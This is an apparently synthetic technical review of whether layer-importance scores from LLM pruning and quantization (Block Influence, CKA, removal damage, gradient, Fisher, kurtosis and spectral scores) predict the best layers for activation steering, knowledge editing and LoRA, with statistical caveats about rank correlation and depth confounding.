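# Can layer importance scores from pruning and quantization predict where steering, editing and safety fine-tuning will work?

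## The two kinds of layer ranking and how to compare them

A large language model is a stack of layers, usually a few dozen, that process text in sequence. Engineers who want a smaller or faster model often rank its layers by how much the model's performance drops when they remove a layer or store it less precisely. Researchers who want to change what a model does, for instance to make it flatter users less or to correct a fact, also have to choose layers. They can try the change at every layer and rank the layers by how well it works. Compression rankings take little compute and often exist already, while ranking layers for a behavioural change usually requires a search. If compression rankings predicted where such changes work, researchers could skip that search.

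The safe way to find where to add a steering vector, a direction that pushes a model towards some behaviour, is to test every layer. This takes many runs. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (Hundia, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 layers at five strengths each, which came to 110 runs for every behaviour in every model. Testing all layers of a 32-layer model this way would take 160. A pruning ranking might narrow the search, but it is not obvious whether to steer at the layers it ranks most important or least important. A layer that the model cannot do without might be where steering has the most effect, or where any disturbance does the most harm. Because both are plausible, a correlation of either sign would be easy to explain afterwards, and a study that does not fix the expected sign in advance is weaker evidence than it seems.

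### Layers and what people do to them

A layer, or transformer block, has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens (the word fragments that a model reads), and a feed-forward network then works on each token separately. For every token the model carries a running vector, the residual stream. Each layer reads this vector and adds its own output to it:

h_l = h_(l−1) + f_l(h_(l−1))

Here h_l is the vector after layer l, f_l is everything layer l computes, and h_0 is the token's initial vector. The final vector is h_0 plus everything the L layers added. A layer therefore never replaces what earlier layers added, although it can cancel some of it.

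Pruning a layer means deleting f_l, so that h_l equals h_(l−1) and later layers receive the stream without that layer's contribution. This makes the model smaller and faster, but somewhat worse. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. *Pruning as a Cooperative Game* (2026) reports that LLaMA-2-7B, which has 32 layers, had a perplexity of 15.4 on one test after losing three layers and 19.8 after losing six, with 4-bit quantization applied after pruning each time.

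Quantization keeps every layer but stores its weights with fewer bits. Four bits allow only 16 distinct values, so each weight is rounded to the nearest one. The direct way to rank layers by quantization sensitivity is to quantize a single layer in a copy of the model, measure the accuracy, and repeat with a fresh copy for each layer. An engineer can then give the sensitive layers more bits. *Evolutionary fine tuning of quantized convolution-based deep learning models* (2026) describes this procedure for image networks, but it can be applied to any kind of network.

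Neither ranking is a fixed property of a model. *APQF* (2026), a method for setting pruning and precision layer by layer, starts from the observation that settings chosen on one dataset do not necessarily carry over to another. Pruning and quantization also interact. In the LLaMA-2-7B experiment, quantizing before choosing which six layers to remove gave a perplexity of 18.6 instead of 19.8. *Pruning as a Cooperative Game* attributes the gain to estimating the layers' contributions on the quantized model.

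Behavioural interventions act on the same stream or on the same weights:

- Steering adds a vector v, multiplied by a strength α, to the stream at a chosen layer while the model runs: h_l becomes h_l + αv. Hundia and colleagues use the most common recipe. They collect pairs of responses that do and do not show a behaviour, record the stream at layer l for each, and take the average difference as v. The weights stay as they were.
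- Knowledge editing changes a few weights, usually in the feed-forward networks of one or several layers, so that the model gives a new answer to one factual question and leaves other facts alone.
- Full fine-tuning continues training on new examples and lets the weights move, either in all layers or only in selected ones.
- LoRA freezes the original weights and trains two thin matrices whose product it adds to them. For a weight matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, matrices of rank 8 have about 65,000 trainable numbers in place of 16.8 million. The user decides which layers get them.

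Researchers often use activation patching to help make these choices. They run the model on two prompts, copy the hidden state at one layer from the first run into the second, and check whether the second run's answer changes to match the first's. If it does, the hidden state at that layer carried the information that determined the answer.

The equation gives a reason to be cautious about the engineer's shortcut. Pruning removes what a layer writes, while steering adds something the layer did not write, and its success depends on how all the later layers process that addition.

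### When an intervention works

An intervention works if it changes the target behaviour and preserves the model's fluency and other abilities. Many experiments measure only the behaviour, which can produce a misleading ranking of layers. Strong steering often makes the model write nonsense, and an automated judge may score that nonsense as successful steering towards, say, hallucination. Hundia and colleagues therefore discard any combination of layer and steering strength unless more than 28 of 32 responses pass a fluency check.

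Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, turns the requirement into a numerical limit. The procedure picks a layer by behaviour, then looks for the strength with the largest behavioural gain among those that lower none of three general-ability scores by more than 1, 3 or 5 percentage points, using the pessimistic end of each confidence interval. With a one-point limit, the procedure chose no steering for 32 of the 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction. With a three-point limit, 55 had a usable strength, and 40 of those kept both their behavioural gain and their general abilities on fresh data. However, the same three-point settings lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a school mathematics test that the limit did not cover, by about ten points on average, though the loss was statistically clear in only 14 of the 56 cases.

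The layer where steering changes a behaviour most can be close to layers where it makes the text incoherent. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) steered Llama-3.3-70B, an 80-layer model, towards compassion while a system prompt told it to be dismissive. Adding a fixed vector worked best at layer 29, but beyond layer 30, high steering strengths severely damaged coherence. They chose the setting that produced the most compassion (or honesty) while keeping at least 90% of the unsteered model's coherence. An importance score that missed the best layer by two or three layers could lead an engineer to steer where high strengths damage coherence.

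Some researchers combine the requirements into one number. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, score each response from 0 to 2 for expression of the target concept (C), relevance to the instruction (I) and fluency (F). They then take the harmonic mean, 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F), which is set to zero if any score is zero. A response that scores 2 for concept and relevance but 0 for fluency therefore gets 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 1.33. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026), a study of steering models towards analogies, chooses its layers by a similar harmonic mean. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, uses both the plain gain and the ratio of gain to harm. This ratio is the rise in the target word's probability divided by the change in the model's predictions on 50 unrelated prompts.

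Knowledge editing is the clearest case where the choice of measure can decide which layer ranks best. *MetaKE* (2026) gives the three usual measures. Efficacy is the share of edited questions that now get the new answer, generalization is the same share for rephrased questions, and specificity is the share of unrelated questions whose answer has not changed. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a sweep over every set of four consecutive layers, using 500 facts. The sets with the highest specificity tended to under-edit, which makes sense because an edit with no effect also leaves unrelated answers unchanged. Specificity was therefore not used to select the layers.

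*Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compares three rules for choosing layers in Gemma3 and shows a smaller reversal. The rule with the best success on the edited questions (96.0%, against 95.2% for causal tracing, a form of activation patching) had the worst success on rephrased ones (91.1% against 93.3%). The gaps are only a point or two, but a compression score that matched one of these orderings would not match the other. The claim that a score predicts editing success is therefore incomplete unless it specifies how success is measured.

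### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Suppose the engineer steers at the layer that the pruning ranking recommends, and it goes well. That outcome could support any of three claims:

- the score finds the best layer;
- the layer it picks beats a random layer or the middle layer;
- the score rules out bad layers.

Testing whether a score finds the best layer requires comparing it with a full sweep of the layers. Hundia and colleagues did this for a score from steering research, which measures how far apart responses with and without the behaviour lie along the steering direction, relative to their spread. On multiple-choice questions, the top-scoring layer recovered a median of 83% of the gain available at the best layer, and the best of the top three recovered 97%. These figures are a useful benchmark for compression scores, but they don't show how well a compression score would do,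 because the steering score uses examples of the behaviour to be changed.

A compression score gives one ranking per model and calibration text, so it can only find the best layer for every behaviour if that layer is the same for all of them. In Raj's experiments, the best layer varied slightly between behaviours. Llama 2 responded most at layer 11 for survival instinct, layer 12 for sycophancy, and layer 13 for five other behaviours. The best layer varied more between models, from layers 11–16 in three models with 32 layers to layers 17–19 in Qwen2.5, which has 28. For knowledge editing, *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) reports that most facts share the same best layer, so a fixed ranking has a better chance of finding it, but the paper adds that existing selection methods have failed to do so.

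Recovering 83% of the best gain does not necessarily mean that a score beats a default choice of layer. Hundia and colleagues left out layers 0–9 because earlier work had found them hard to steer, and they compared their picks with the best layer, not with a random one. If most of the remaining layers steer tolerably, a random pick would also recover a good part of the gain. *TopoSteer* (Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues, 2026) did include random choice. When steering at a single layer, a related separability score did worse than random choice in three of five models. In Qwen2.5-3B, the average probability of the desired answer was 61.1% when the score chose the layer, 63.9% with random layers and 64.3% with no steering. The two experiments differ in where they read the residual stream and in whether they tuned the steering strength, so their results do not directly contradict each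 other.

The choice of default also affects how much a comparison shows. In Billa's demonstration on Gemma-2-2B, steering at the middle layer failed to turn answers about London into answers about Paris, while steering at a late layer succeeded. In such a case, beating the middle layer is only weak evidence that a score is useful. For LoRA, the natural control is to train the same number of randomly chosen layers. *Where to Adapt Matters* (2026) reports that layers chosen by the similarity between their input and output did better than such a random set in three models. Pruning methods use the same similarity, so this result is closer to the engineer's question than any of the steering results above.

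The most modest claim is that a score can rule out bad layers, and even that can be very useful. A score that reliably discarded half of 32 layers without losing the good ones would cut the sweep from 160 runs to 80. It would also have caught the sort of failure that Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*. They found that a simple classifier could best read an emotion from the residual stream of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B at the last layer, but steering towards joy there had no more effect than adding a random vector.

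In their three models, steering worked best between 48% and 74% of the way through the network, which in a 32-layer model would mean roughly layers 15 to 23. Choosing a layer within that range still takes a search. Their headline result, a 26-fold advantage over the last layer, compares steering four layers with steering one. A single layer inside the range had about seven times the last layer's effect, with a confidence interval that just included zero. *DimSteer* (2026), which steers writing style in Qwen3.5-4B, likewise found that layers 18 to 24 were usable but that no single layer was best across prompts.

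Importance rankings may be more reliable at the top and bottom than in the middle. *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps* (2026) compares rankings before and after pruning and finds that the highest- and lowest-ranked parts mostly keep their places, while those in between move around. The paper ranks parts within a layer, though, and whole layers may not behave the same way.

### Spearman's rho

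Most studies summarise the agreement between two rankings by Spearman's rho. Each layer gets a rank from the score and another from the intervention, and rho is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation of the ranks. Without ties there is a shortcut:

rho = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a layer's two ranks and n the number of layers. If five layers have the ranks 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on one list and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on the other, the squared differences sum to 4 and rho is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Identical orderings give 1, reversed orderings give −1, and unrelated ones give values near 0.

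Rho measures agreement across the whole ordering, while the engineer only needs to find the best layers. A score that identified the best of 32 layers but ordered the other 31 at random would be exactly what the engineer wants, yet its rho would average about 0.09. A score could also have a high rho because it separates 16 good layers from 16 poor ones, without showing which good layer to use. Rho therefore mainly measures whether a score sorts layers broadly, and studies are more informative when they also report how much of the best layer's gain the top-ranked layer recovers.

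The number of layers limits how precisely rho can be estimated. *Where to Adapt Matters* follows the usual practice of counting each layer as one observation, so a 32-layer model gives 32 observations. An approximate 95% interval is found by transforming rho with the inverse hyperbolic tangent, adding and subtracting 1.96/√(n − 3), where n is the number of layers, and transforming back. For rho = 0.4 and n = 32, the transformed value is 0.42 and the margin is 0.36, so the interval runs from about 0.06 to 0.66, which is compatible with either a weak predictor or a fairly good one.

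Even this is too optimistic, because neighbouring layers resemble one another. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes steering blocks of five layers at once, on the grounds that the causal effect spreads over neighbouring layers. If 32 layers are equivalent to only ten independent ones, the interval for rho = 0.4 widens to between −0.31 and 0.82, and a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 before its interval excludes zero. Ten is an illustrative figure, since the true number varies and few studies estimate it.

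*CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding the parts of a network that carry out a task, has a sample this small. Across nine averages, it reports a correlation of 0.23 between how faithfully different methods identify those parts and how much accuracy survives when those methods are used to choose what to protect from quantization. The same arithmetic gives an interval from −0.51 to 0.78. Testing many scores at once also makes chance findings more likely. *DepthKV* (2026) correlates several measures, taken at different points inside each layer, with the damage from pruning that layer's stored record of earlier tokens. It highlights correlations with p below 0.05, a threshold that about one in twenty unrelated pairs will pass by luck.

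### Depth as a hidden cause

Two quantities that both change with depth will correlate even if they are otherwise unrelated. Many quantities in a language model change with depth, including the length of the residual-stream vector, so adding a vector of fixed length makes a different relative change at each layer. Raj therefore reports steering strength as a fraction of the stream vector's typical length at each layer, and Wang and colleagues scale their vectors to its current length.

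Partial correlation is the usual statistical remedy. With x for the score, y for the success of the intervention and z for the layer's number:

r_xy·z = (r_xy − r_xz · r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

The formula removes from both x and y whatever a linear function of depth can predict, then correlates what remains. Suppose the score and the success each correlate at 0.8 with depth and at 0.64 with each other. The numerator is then 0.64 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0, so depth accounts for all of the correlation between them. Such a score still predicts success, but the engineer could use the layer's number instead.

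Billa's study scores each layer by the share of prompts for which the model's output matrix, applied to the residual stream at that layer, already gives the right next word. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, this share was zero up to layer 15 and climbed steeply from about layer 18, and steering also worked better in later layers. The pooled rank correlation between score and steering effect across five kinds of task was 0.78. With layer number held constant, the partial correlation was 0.51, though the two figures are not strictly comparable because the first uses ranks and the second uses raw values. The drop varied by task. The partial correlation was still 0.87 for sequences of days, months and letters, but it fell to 0.37 for geography and was no longer statistically significant.

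The standard correction can fail without warning when a straight line describes a depth pattern poorly. For example, a compression score might be high at both ends of the network and low in the middle, while a steering effect is low at both ends and high in the middle. If both curves are symmetric, neither correlates with layer number, so the correction subtracts nothing and leaves a strong negative correlation between them, even if they have unrelated causes. Adding the square of the layer number as a second control removes a simple hump like this. Comparing layers only within the middle third also removes most of it, but it leaves about ten layers to compare.

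## How compression methods score a layer

Measuring compression damage directly means running the whole model again for each layer, so many methods use an estimate that takes less compute. An engineer should check that the estimate predicts compression damage before using it to predict anything else. A score that fails this check could still happen to track where steering or editing works, but there would be little reason to expect it.

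### Similarity between a layer's input and output

Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, introduced Block Influence, which compares the residual stream before and after a layer:

BI_l = 1 − average of (h_(l−1) · h_l) / (|h_(l−1)| |h_l|)

The average runs over all tokens in the calibration data, the sample of text used to compute the score. This text needs no labels (Men and colleagues used books), and a single pass over it is enough to score every layer. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so a layer that barely changes the stream's direction scores close to 0. ShortGPT removes the lowest-scoring layers.

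Block Influence depends only on how far a layer turns the residual stream, so a layer that doubled the stream's length without turning it would score 0. Adding the same vector turns a longer stream less. If a layer adds a vector perpendicular to the stream and a tenth as long, its score is about 0.005. If the stream were twice as long, the same vector would score about 0.001. Since the stream tends to grow with depth, later layers get lower scores for adding the same amount, which is one way depth affects the ranking.

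Removing 10 of LLaMA-2-13B's 40 layers, chosen by this score, lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, only from 55.0% to 52.2%. The damage varied across tests. LLaMA-2-7B kept 86% of its average benchmark score after losing about 27% of its parameters, but its score on XSum, a summarization test, fell from 19.4 to 0.7.

Some methods replace the cosine with centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let X and Y hold the vectors for the same inputs at two layers, one row per input, with the column averages subtracted. Then

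CKA = ‖Y′X‖² / (‖X′X‖ ‖Y′Y‖)

where ′ swaps rows and columns and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. CKA is 1 when the inputs have the same pattern of similarities to one another at both layers, even if the whole set of vectors has rotated. *StructLens* (2026) prunes models with cosine, CKA and several other versions of Block Influence, and reports that the best version is the same within a model family. An engineer therefore can't assume that a choice made for Llama carries over to Qwen.

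### Removal damage

The most direct score is the damage itself: delete a layer, run the model, and record how much perplexity rises or accuracy falls. Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, define an accuracy version that corrects for guessing:

relevance_l = 1 − max(A_(−l) − r, 0) / max(A − r, 0)

Here A is the full model's accuracy, A_(−l) is its accuracy without layer l, and r is the accuracy of random guessing. If removing a layer lowers accuracy on four-option questions from 85% to 55%, the relevance is 1 − 30/60 = 0.5. A value of 1 means accuracy fell to the level of random guessing, and a negative value means removing the layer raised accuracy.

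Removal damage takes more computing time than Block Influence. For a model with N layers and T calibration texts, Block Influence takes T runs and removal damage takes N × T. When Hinostroza and colleagues pruned a quarter of LLaMA-3-8B, recalculating the scores after each removal, the cosine score took about nine minutes on average, while accuracy and perplexity each took 4.6 hours.

### Gradients and curvature

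Calculus offers a way to estimate the damage without deleting anything. Let L be the loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, and d the change in a layer's weights. For small changes,

dL = g·d + ½ d′Hd

The gradient g is the slope of the loss along each weight. The Hessian H contains the second derivatives, which describe the curvature of the loss, or how those slopes change as the weights change.

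Deleting a weight w means d = −w. Keeping only the first term gives the first-order or Taylor score, the sum of |g_i w_i| over a layer's weights. *Reassessing Layer Pruning in LLMs* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) compares it with six other selection rules. The score needs only a forward and a backward pass per text, but pruning LLaMA-3-8B this way took Hinostroza and colleagues 10.4 hours, longer than deleting layers one at a time.

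The first term is unreliable for a trained model. Training pushes the average gradient towards zero, leaving a small, noisy value, and deleting a whole layer is too large a change for the first term to approximate well. Summing absolute values also adds up contributions that would otherwise partly cancel.

The second term is more informative near a minimum, but H for seven billion weights has about 5 × 10^19 entries. Methods therefore usually keep only its diagonal, and often replace each diagonal entry with the empirical Fisher information, F_i, which is the average of g_i² over the calibration texts. The two values are close when the model predicts the text well. The estimated damage is ½ Σ F_i d_i². *Where to Adapt Matters* compares Fisher scores of this kind with input–output similarity, the measure it uses to place LoRA.

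Under this estimate, pruning and quantization can rank layers differently. The estimate for pruning a layer is ½ Σ F_i w_i². Quantization rounds each weight to a grid with spacing s. If the rounding errors are spread evenly, their average square is s²/12, so the estimate becomes (s²/24) Σ F_i. A layer whose sensitive weights are large can therefore have a high pruning estimate but a low quantization estimate if its grid is fine.

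A few outlier weights can make the quantization grid coarse. Suppose a matrix has typical weights of 0.02 and a largest weight of 0.1. Sixteen evenly spaced values from −0.1 to 0.1 are 0.013 apart. If the largest weight is 0.4 instead, the spacing grows to 0.053, and most of the weights round to one of two values. The outlier hardly changes the pruning estimate unless the loss is very sensitive to it. Practical quantizers reduce the effect of outliers by giving each small group of weights its own grid.

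Ordinary gradient and Hessian scores describe the loss at the original weights and take no account of the actual rounding error, as Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) object in *FAMPWQ*. Their alternative rounds one weight matrix at a time and measures how far its Fisher values move:

s_l = |F(w + d) − F(w)| / |F(w)|

Lee and colleagues call each matrix a layer, so by their count LLaMA-3-8B has 224 layers in its 32 blocks. They found that some matrices, particularly the value matrices in attention and the output matrices of the feed-forward networks, are orders of magnitude more sensitive than others. A single score for a whole block averages over these differences, and the ranking of blocks will depend on the averaging method.

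### Quantizing one layer at a time

An engineer who quantizes one layer at a time can compare the model's outputs before and after instead of measuring accuracy. Kong, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *A KL Lens on Quantization*, test two ways of comparing them. The signal-to-quantization-noise ratio (SQNR) works on logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities:

SQNR = 10 log₁₀ (average z² / average (z − ẑ)²)

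where z is an original logit and ẑ the logit after rounding. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence works on the probabilities themselves:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P log(P/Q)

where P and Q are the two sets of next-token probabilities. A simple example shows the advantage of KL. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves all probabilities unchanged, so KL is zero, but the SQNR can become arbitrarily bad.

Kong and colleagues compared both rankings with the rise in perplexity when they quantized each layer alone. They used Kendall's tau, which is the share of layer pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. KL averaged 0.79 and SQNR 0.76, so they ordered about 90% and 88% of pairs correctly. Both figures are high, but the two scores are closely related to perplexity, which is also available once the rounded model has run on the text.

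KL also worked in only one direction. With the original and rounded models swapped in the formula, tau was about −0.14. As the paper describes the two directions, its proof linking KL to perplexity covers the one that failed, so either the labels are swapped somewhere or the proof does not explain the result. Another limitation is that all six models are either state-space models, which update a running state instead of using attention, or hybrids that do both.

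Even the results of a direct test depend on the rounding method. *SPEAR* (2026) compares the sensitivity of model components under different quantizers and finds rank correlations between 0.77 and 0.98. However, 7% to 32% of the components in the most sensitive 30% under one quantizer were not in the most sensitive 30% under the other.

### Scores from the weights alone

The cheapest scores need no text at all. The simplest adds up the sizes of a layer's weights. AlphaPruning, which Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) introduced in *AlphaPruning*, looks at the shape of each weight matrix's spectrum instead. It computes the eigenvalues λ of W′W, which measure how strongly the matrix W stretches vectors in different directions, and fits a power law to the largest ones, p(λ) ∝ λ^(−α). With n eigenvalues in ascending order and k of them in the tail, the estimated exponent is

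α = 1 + k / Σ ln(λ_(n−i+1) / λ_(n−k)), summed over i = 1 to k

A low α means a heavy tail, with a few eigenvalues far above the rest. Lu, Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that training has put more structure into the matrix. They therefore average α over the matrices in a block and delete fewer weights from blocks where the average is low. The method sets what share of each layer's weights to delete and doesn't remove whole layers.

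They tested several weight-only measures by deleting 70% of the weights in LLaMA-7B. Measures of shape generally did better than measures of size, and α did best. Using a measure of size could be much worse than pruning every layer equally. With Wanda, a popular rule for choosing weights within a layer, allocation by the largest eigenvalue gave a perplexity of 247, compared with 86 for equal pruning.

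For quantization, the obvious thing to look for is outliers. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Superior Quantization Accuracy*, proposed KurtBoost, which gives more memory to layers whose weights have high kurtosis:

κ = average (w − μ)⁴ / (average (w − μ)²)² − 3

where μ is the mean weight. Kurtosis is 0 for a normal distribution and grows with extreme values.

Outliers turn out to be only part of the problem. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outliers*, quantized layers separately and found some with low kurtosis that still raised perplexity sharply. These layers had high "structural expressiveness", which the paper computes from a matrix's singular values σ_i (the square roots of the eigenvalues above):

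E = (Σ σ_i) × exp(−Σ p_i log p_i), with p_i = σ_i / Σ σ_i

The exponential is roughly the number of directions the matrix uses. It is 100 for 100 equal singular values and close to 1 if a single value dominates. The full method also weights each singular value according to the matrix's role in the layer, then combines the result with kurtosis. At an average of three bits per weight, Llama-3.1-8B had a perplexity of 7.25 with this score and 7.74 with KurtBoost, compared with 6.24 before quantization.

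These two spectral scores are hard to reconcile. AlphaPruning protects matrices in which a few directions dominate, while *Beyond Outliers*, for a given total size, protects those that use many directions evenly. Both may be right, because they serve different kinds of compression, but an engineer who used a spectral ranking for steering would have to choose between them.

### Can a layer with a low similarity score be crucial?

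Hinostroza and colleagues prove that the layer with the lowest cosine score in a model can be essential. For any calibration set with distinct texts, they construct a transformer that answers everything correctly but gets every answer wrong once that layer is removed. The layer's score can be made arbitrarily low.

The construction requires one layer to make a tiny change that later layers amplify, and other layers to make large changes that don't affect the answer. For example, the first layer might write +0.01 into one coordinate for "yes" and −0.01 for "no", and a later layer might multiply that coordinate by 1,000. The first layer barely changes the direction of the residual stream, but without it the model has no answer to amplify.

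This proves only that the failure is possible. Hinostroza and colleagues provide evidence on how common it is. They removed layers one at a time from three models and measured accuracy on ten datasets. The correlation between cosine score and change in accuracy was −0.46 in Pythia, −0.23 in Mistral and −0.15 in OLMo. A useful score should have a negative correlation, since removing a high-scoring layer should lower accuracy. The relationship was nearly absent in OLMo, where layer 16 had a very low cosine score but removing it cut accuracy by 66% on average.

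The paper also reports that the cosine score gave a layer the wrong rank in 93.8% of cases. This error rate makes the score look worse than it is, because the test requires an exact match among 28 layers. A random ordering would fail it 96.4% of the time. The correlations are more informative, but they exclude the first two and last two layers, which are easy to recognise as important. Including them would probably raise the correlations, which may partly explain why Men and colleagues, who plotted the whole network, saw a clear positive relationship between Block Influence and the damage from removing a layer.

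*Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* (2026) also finds that how well a score works depends on the model. A score based on how much a layer amplifies or shrinks errors passing through it correlated with removal damage at 0.46 in LLaMA-2-7B but only 0.12 in Mistral-7B. In Mistral, the length of a layer's output relative to its input stream did better, at 0.48. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) offers some support for Block Influence, reporting that it was much better than a rival score at picking layers that are safe to remove in both models tested. But the rival score came from a measure of how much of its depth a whole model uses, and the paper does not propose it for pruning.

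CKA failed in the same way on a robot control model. In *AutoPruner*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) pruned models that turn camera images and instructions into movements. In one, StarVLA, layer 6 had a CKA of 0.9986 with its neighbour, which made it the first candidate for deletion. The full model succeeds in 93% to 99.6% of attempts, depending on the set of tasks, but deleting layer 6 pushed success below 90%.

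Lin and colleagues instead skip each layer and measure how far the robot's planned actions move. On one set of tasks, the robot still succeeded 72% of the time after deleting the eight layers this method ranked least important, compared with 44% for CKA and 0% for a single random choice of layers. When they held the size of the initial disturbance constant, the disturbance that reached the model's final readout correlated with the change in actions at 0.66 to 0.86. The size of the initial disturbance mattered much less when they held the disturbance at the readout constant. Similarity scores measure the disturbance where it starts, which would explain why they miss important layers if language models behave the same way.

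### Removing the last layers

In *Reassessing Layer Pruning in LLMs*, Lu and colleagues compared elaborate scores with simply removing the last layers, which needs no measurement. They deleted about a quarter of the layers from four models, fine-tuned what was left with LoRA, and averaged accuracy over eight tests. Across the models, removing the last layers gave 50.6%, compared with 45.3% for removal damage in perplexity, 44.2% for the Taylor score, 42.9% for Block Influence and 34.1% for random choice. Gemma2-2B was the only model where the Taylor score did slightly better than removing the last layers. The version published at ICLR 2026, by Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), reports gains of 4.3 to 9.6% over existing pruning methods on the much larger Llama-3-70B, but those gains are also partly due to a different way of fine-tuning the pruned model.

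The ranking of the methods depends on the test. In Llama-3.1-8B, the model without its last layers scored 63% on MMLU and 54% on its Chinese counterpart, while the model pruned by perplexity scored 34% and 27%. On the other six tests, which cover common sense and school science, pruning by perplexity beat removing the last layers by about three points on average, and pruning by the Taylor score beat it by more than four. Men and colleagues had similarly found that removing the last layers preserved MMLU scores well but did poorly on perplexity. Removing the last layers has the higher average across these eight tests, but a different selection of tests could reverse the order.

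The Taylor score may also have performed worse because the main comparison computed it on only ten short texts. In a separate check on Llama-3.1-8B, Lu and colleagues got an average accuracy of 36% when they computed the score on one to ten texts and 55% when they used 30 or 50. The 55% is higher than the 52.7% from removing the last layers in the main comparison. However, the main comparison gives 48% for the Taylor score with ten texts, not 36%, so the two sets of runs do not match exactly.

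Fine-tuning after pruning makes the scoring methods even harder to tell apart. When Hinostroza and colleagues removed a quarter of LLaMA-3-8B's layers and retrained it, accuracy-based pruning kept 60.5% of the possible score above guessing, cosine-based pruning kept 59.6%, and random removal was only slightly lower. Without retraining, and with calibration questions from all eight benchmarks, average accuracy was 65.0% for accuracy-based pruning, 60.1% for cosine, 56.1% for Taylor and 47.1% for perplexity, compared with 70.0% for the unpruned model.

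The cosine score therefore gave a reasonable set of layers to remove, even though it poorly predicted the damage from removing individual layers. The weak layer-by-layer correlations matter more for choosing a single layer to steer.

### Can a gradient score be worse than random?

In *PALS*, Jamshidi and Shvets (2026) deleted half the weights in LLaMA-2-7B, using various scores to vary the share deleted from each layer between 45% and 55%. Deleting the same share from every layer gave a perplexity of 12.9, and random shares gave 24.4. Shares based on the Taylor score gave 38.6, and those based on the overall size of the gradient gave 47.3. Their own score, the 99th percentile of the values flowing through a layer, gave 11.0.

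The numbers are dramatic, but they come from one model, and the random and gradient results are single runs. The printed formula also contradicts the text. It sets the fraction of a layer's weights to delete to the target plus a multiple of the layer's score, so high-scoring layers lose more weights, but the text says they lose fewer. The gradient runs used the same formula with a different score. If the code follows the printed formula, those runs pruned the layers with the largest gradients most heavily, so a result worse than random would not be surprising.

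Gradient scores did better in Lu and colleagues' comparison, where the Taylor score clearly beat random choice in three models and tied with it in Vicuna-7B. *PALS* is a good reason to test a gradient score before relying on it, but it does not show that gradient scores are generally misleading.

### One layer or several

Single-layer scores are also less informative when an engineer removes several layers. *Rethinking Layer Redundancy* (2026) points out that deleting one layer changes the stream that later layers receive, so the damage from two deletions is generally not the sum of the damage from each alone. In Lin and colleagues' robot models, the combined effect on the planned actions was smaller than the sum for at least 94% of layer pairs. This matters less for steering or editing at one layer than for fine-tuning a selected group of layers.

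The choice of calibration data can matter as much as the choice of score. When Hinostroza and colleagues computed their accuracy score on general web text instead of benchmark questions, the pruned model's average fell from 65.0% to 50.2%, while the cosine score gave a stable 60%. The layers that matter also vary with the task. In *Beyond Activation Alignment* (2026), two of the eight LLaMA-3-8B layers most sensitive to quantization for perplexity were also among the eight most sensitive for mathematics, which is the overlap expected by chance.

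| Score | What the method perturbs | What it measures | Data needed | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block Influence | Nothing | Angle between a layer's input and output | Unlabelled text | Very low for OLMo's layer 16, whose removal cuts accuracy by 66% |
| CKA | Nothing | Whether inputs keep the same pattern of similarities | Unlabelled inputs | 0.9986 for a StarVLA layer that the robot needs |
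| Removal damage | One whole layer | Rise in perplexity or fall in accuracy | Text, or questions with answers | Separate damages do not add up; results depend heavily on calibration data |
| Gradient times weight (Taylor) | Nothing; estimates deletion from the slope | Sum of \|g_i w_i\| | Text and a backward pass | Worse than random in *PALS*, in single runs on one model |
| Fisher or Hessian | Usually nothing; Lee and colleagues round one matrix | Curvature of the loss, or its change after rounding | Text and a backward pass | Curvature estimates hold only for small changes |
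| One-layer quantization | Precision of one layer | KL divergence, SQNR or rise in perplexity | Text | Up to 32% of the most sensitive components change with the quantizer |
| Spectral exponent (AlphaPruning) | Nothing | Tail of the weight spectrum | None | Depends on where the fitted tail begins |
| Kurtosis | Nothing | Outliers among the weights | None | Misses sensitive layers that have few outliers |

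## Theory: why removal damage and intervention success can differ

A layer may be a good place to steer even if removing it does little damage to the model. Removing a layer and steering just after it change the residual stream at the same point, and the same later layers process the change. But they change the stream by different vectors, and researchers usually judge them by different losses. For small changes, we can use calculus to work out the effect of each difference.

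### The effect of each operation on the loss

Let g now be the gradient of a loss with respect to the stream after layer l, not with respect to the weights. An operation that changes the stream by a small vector u changes the loss by about g·u. Removal takes away the layer's output f_l, and steering adds αv, so

removal: ΔL ≈ −g·f_l

steering: ΔL ≈ α(g·v)

Both formulas contain g, which summarises how the later layers respond. The two rankings would agree if only g varied between layers, but f_l and v vary too. The losses also have different gradients, because a pruning score uses the loss on general text, while steering is meant to produce a target behaviour, such as a higher probability of the candid answer.

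Quantization writes a small error e into the stream at each token. In a trained model the first-order effects g·e roughly cancel across tokens, which leaves the curvature term. Xu (2026), in *Activation Sensitivity as a Unifying Principle for Post-Training Quantization*, shows that under the Fisher approximation this term is

quantization: ΔL ≈ ½ × average of (g·e)²

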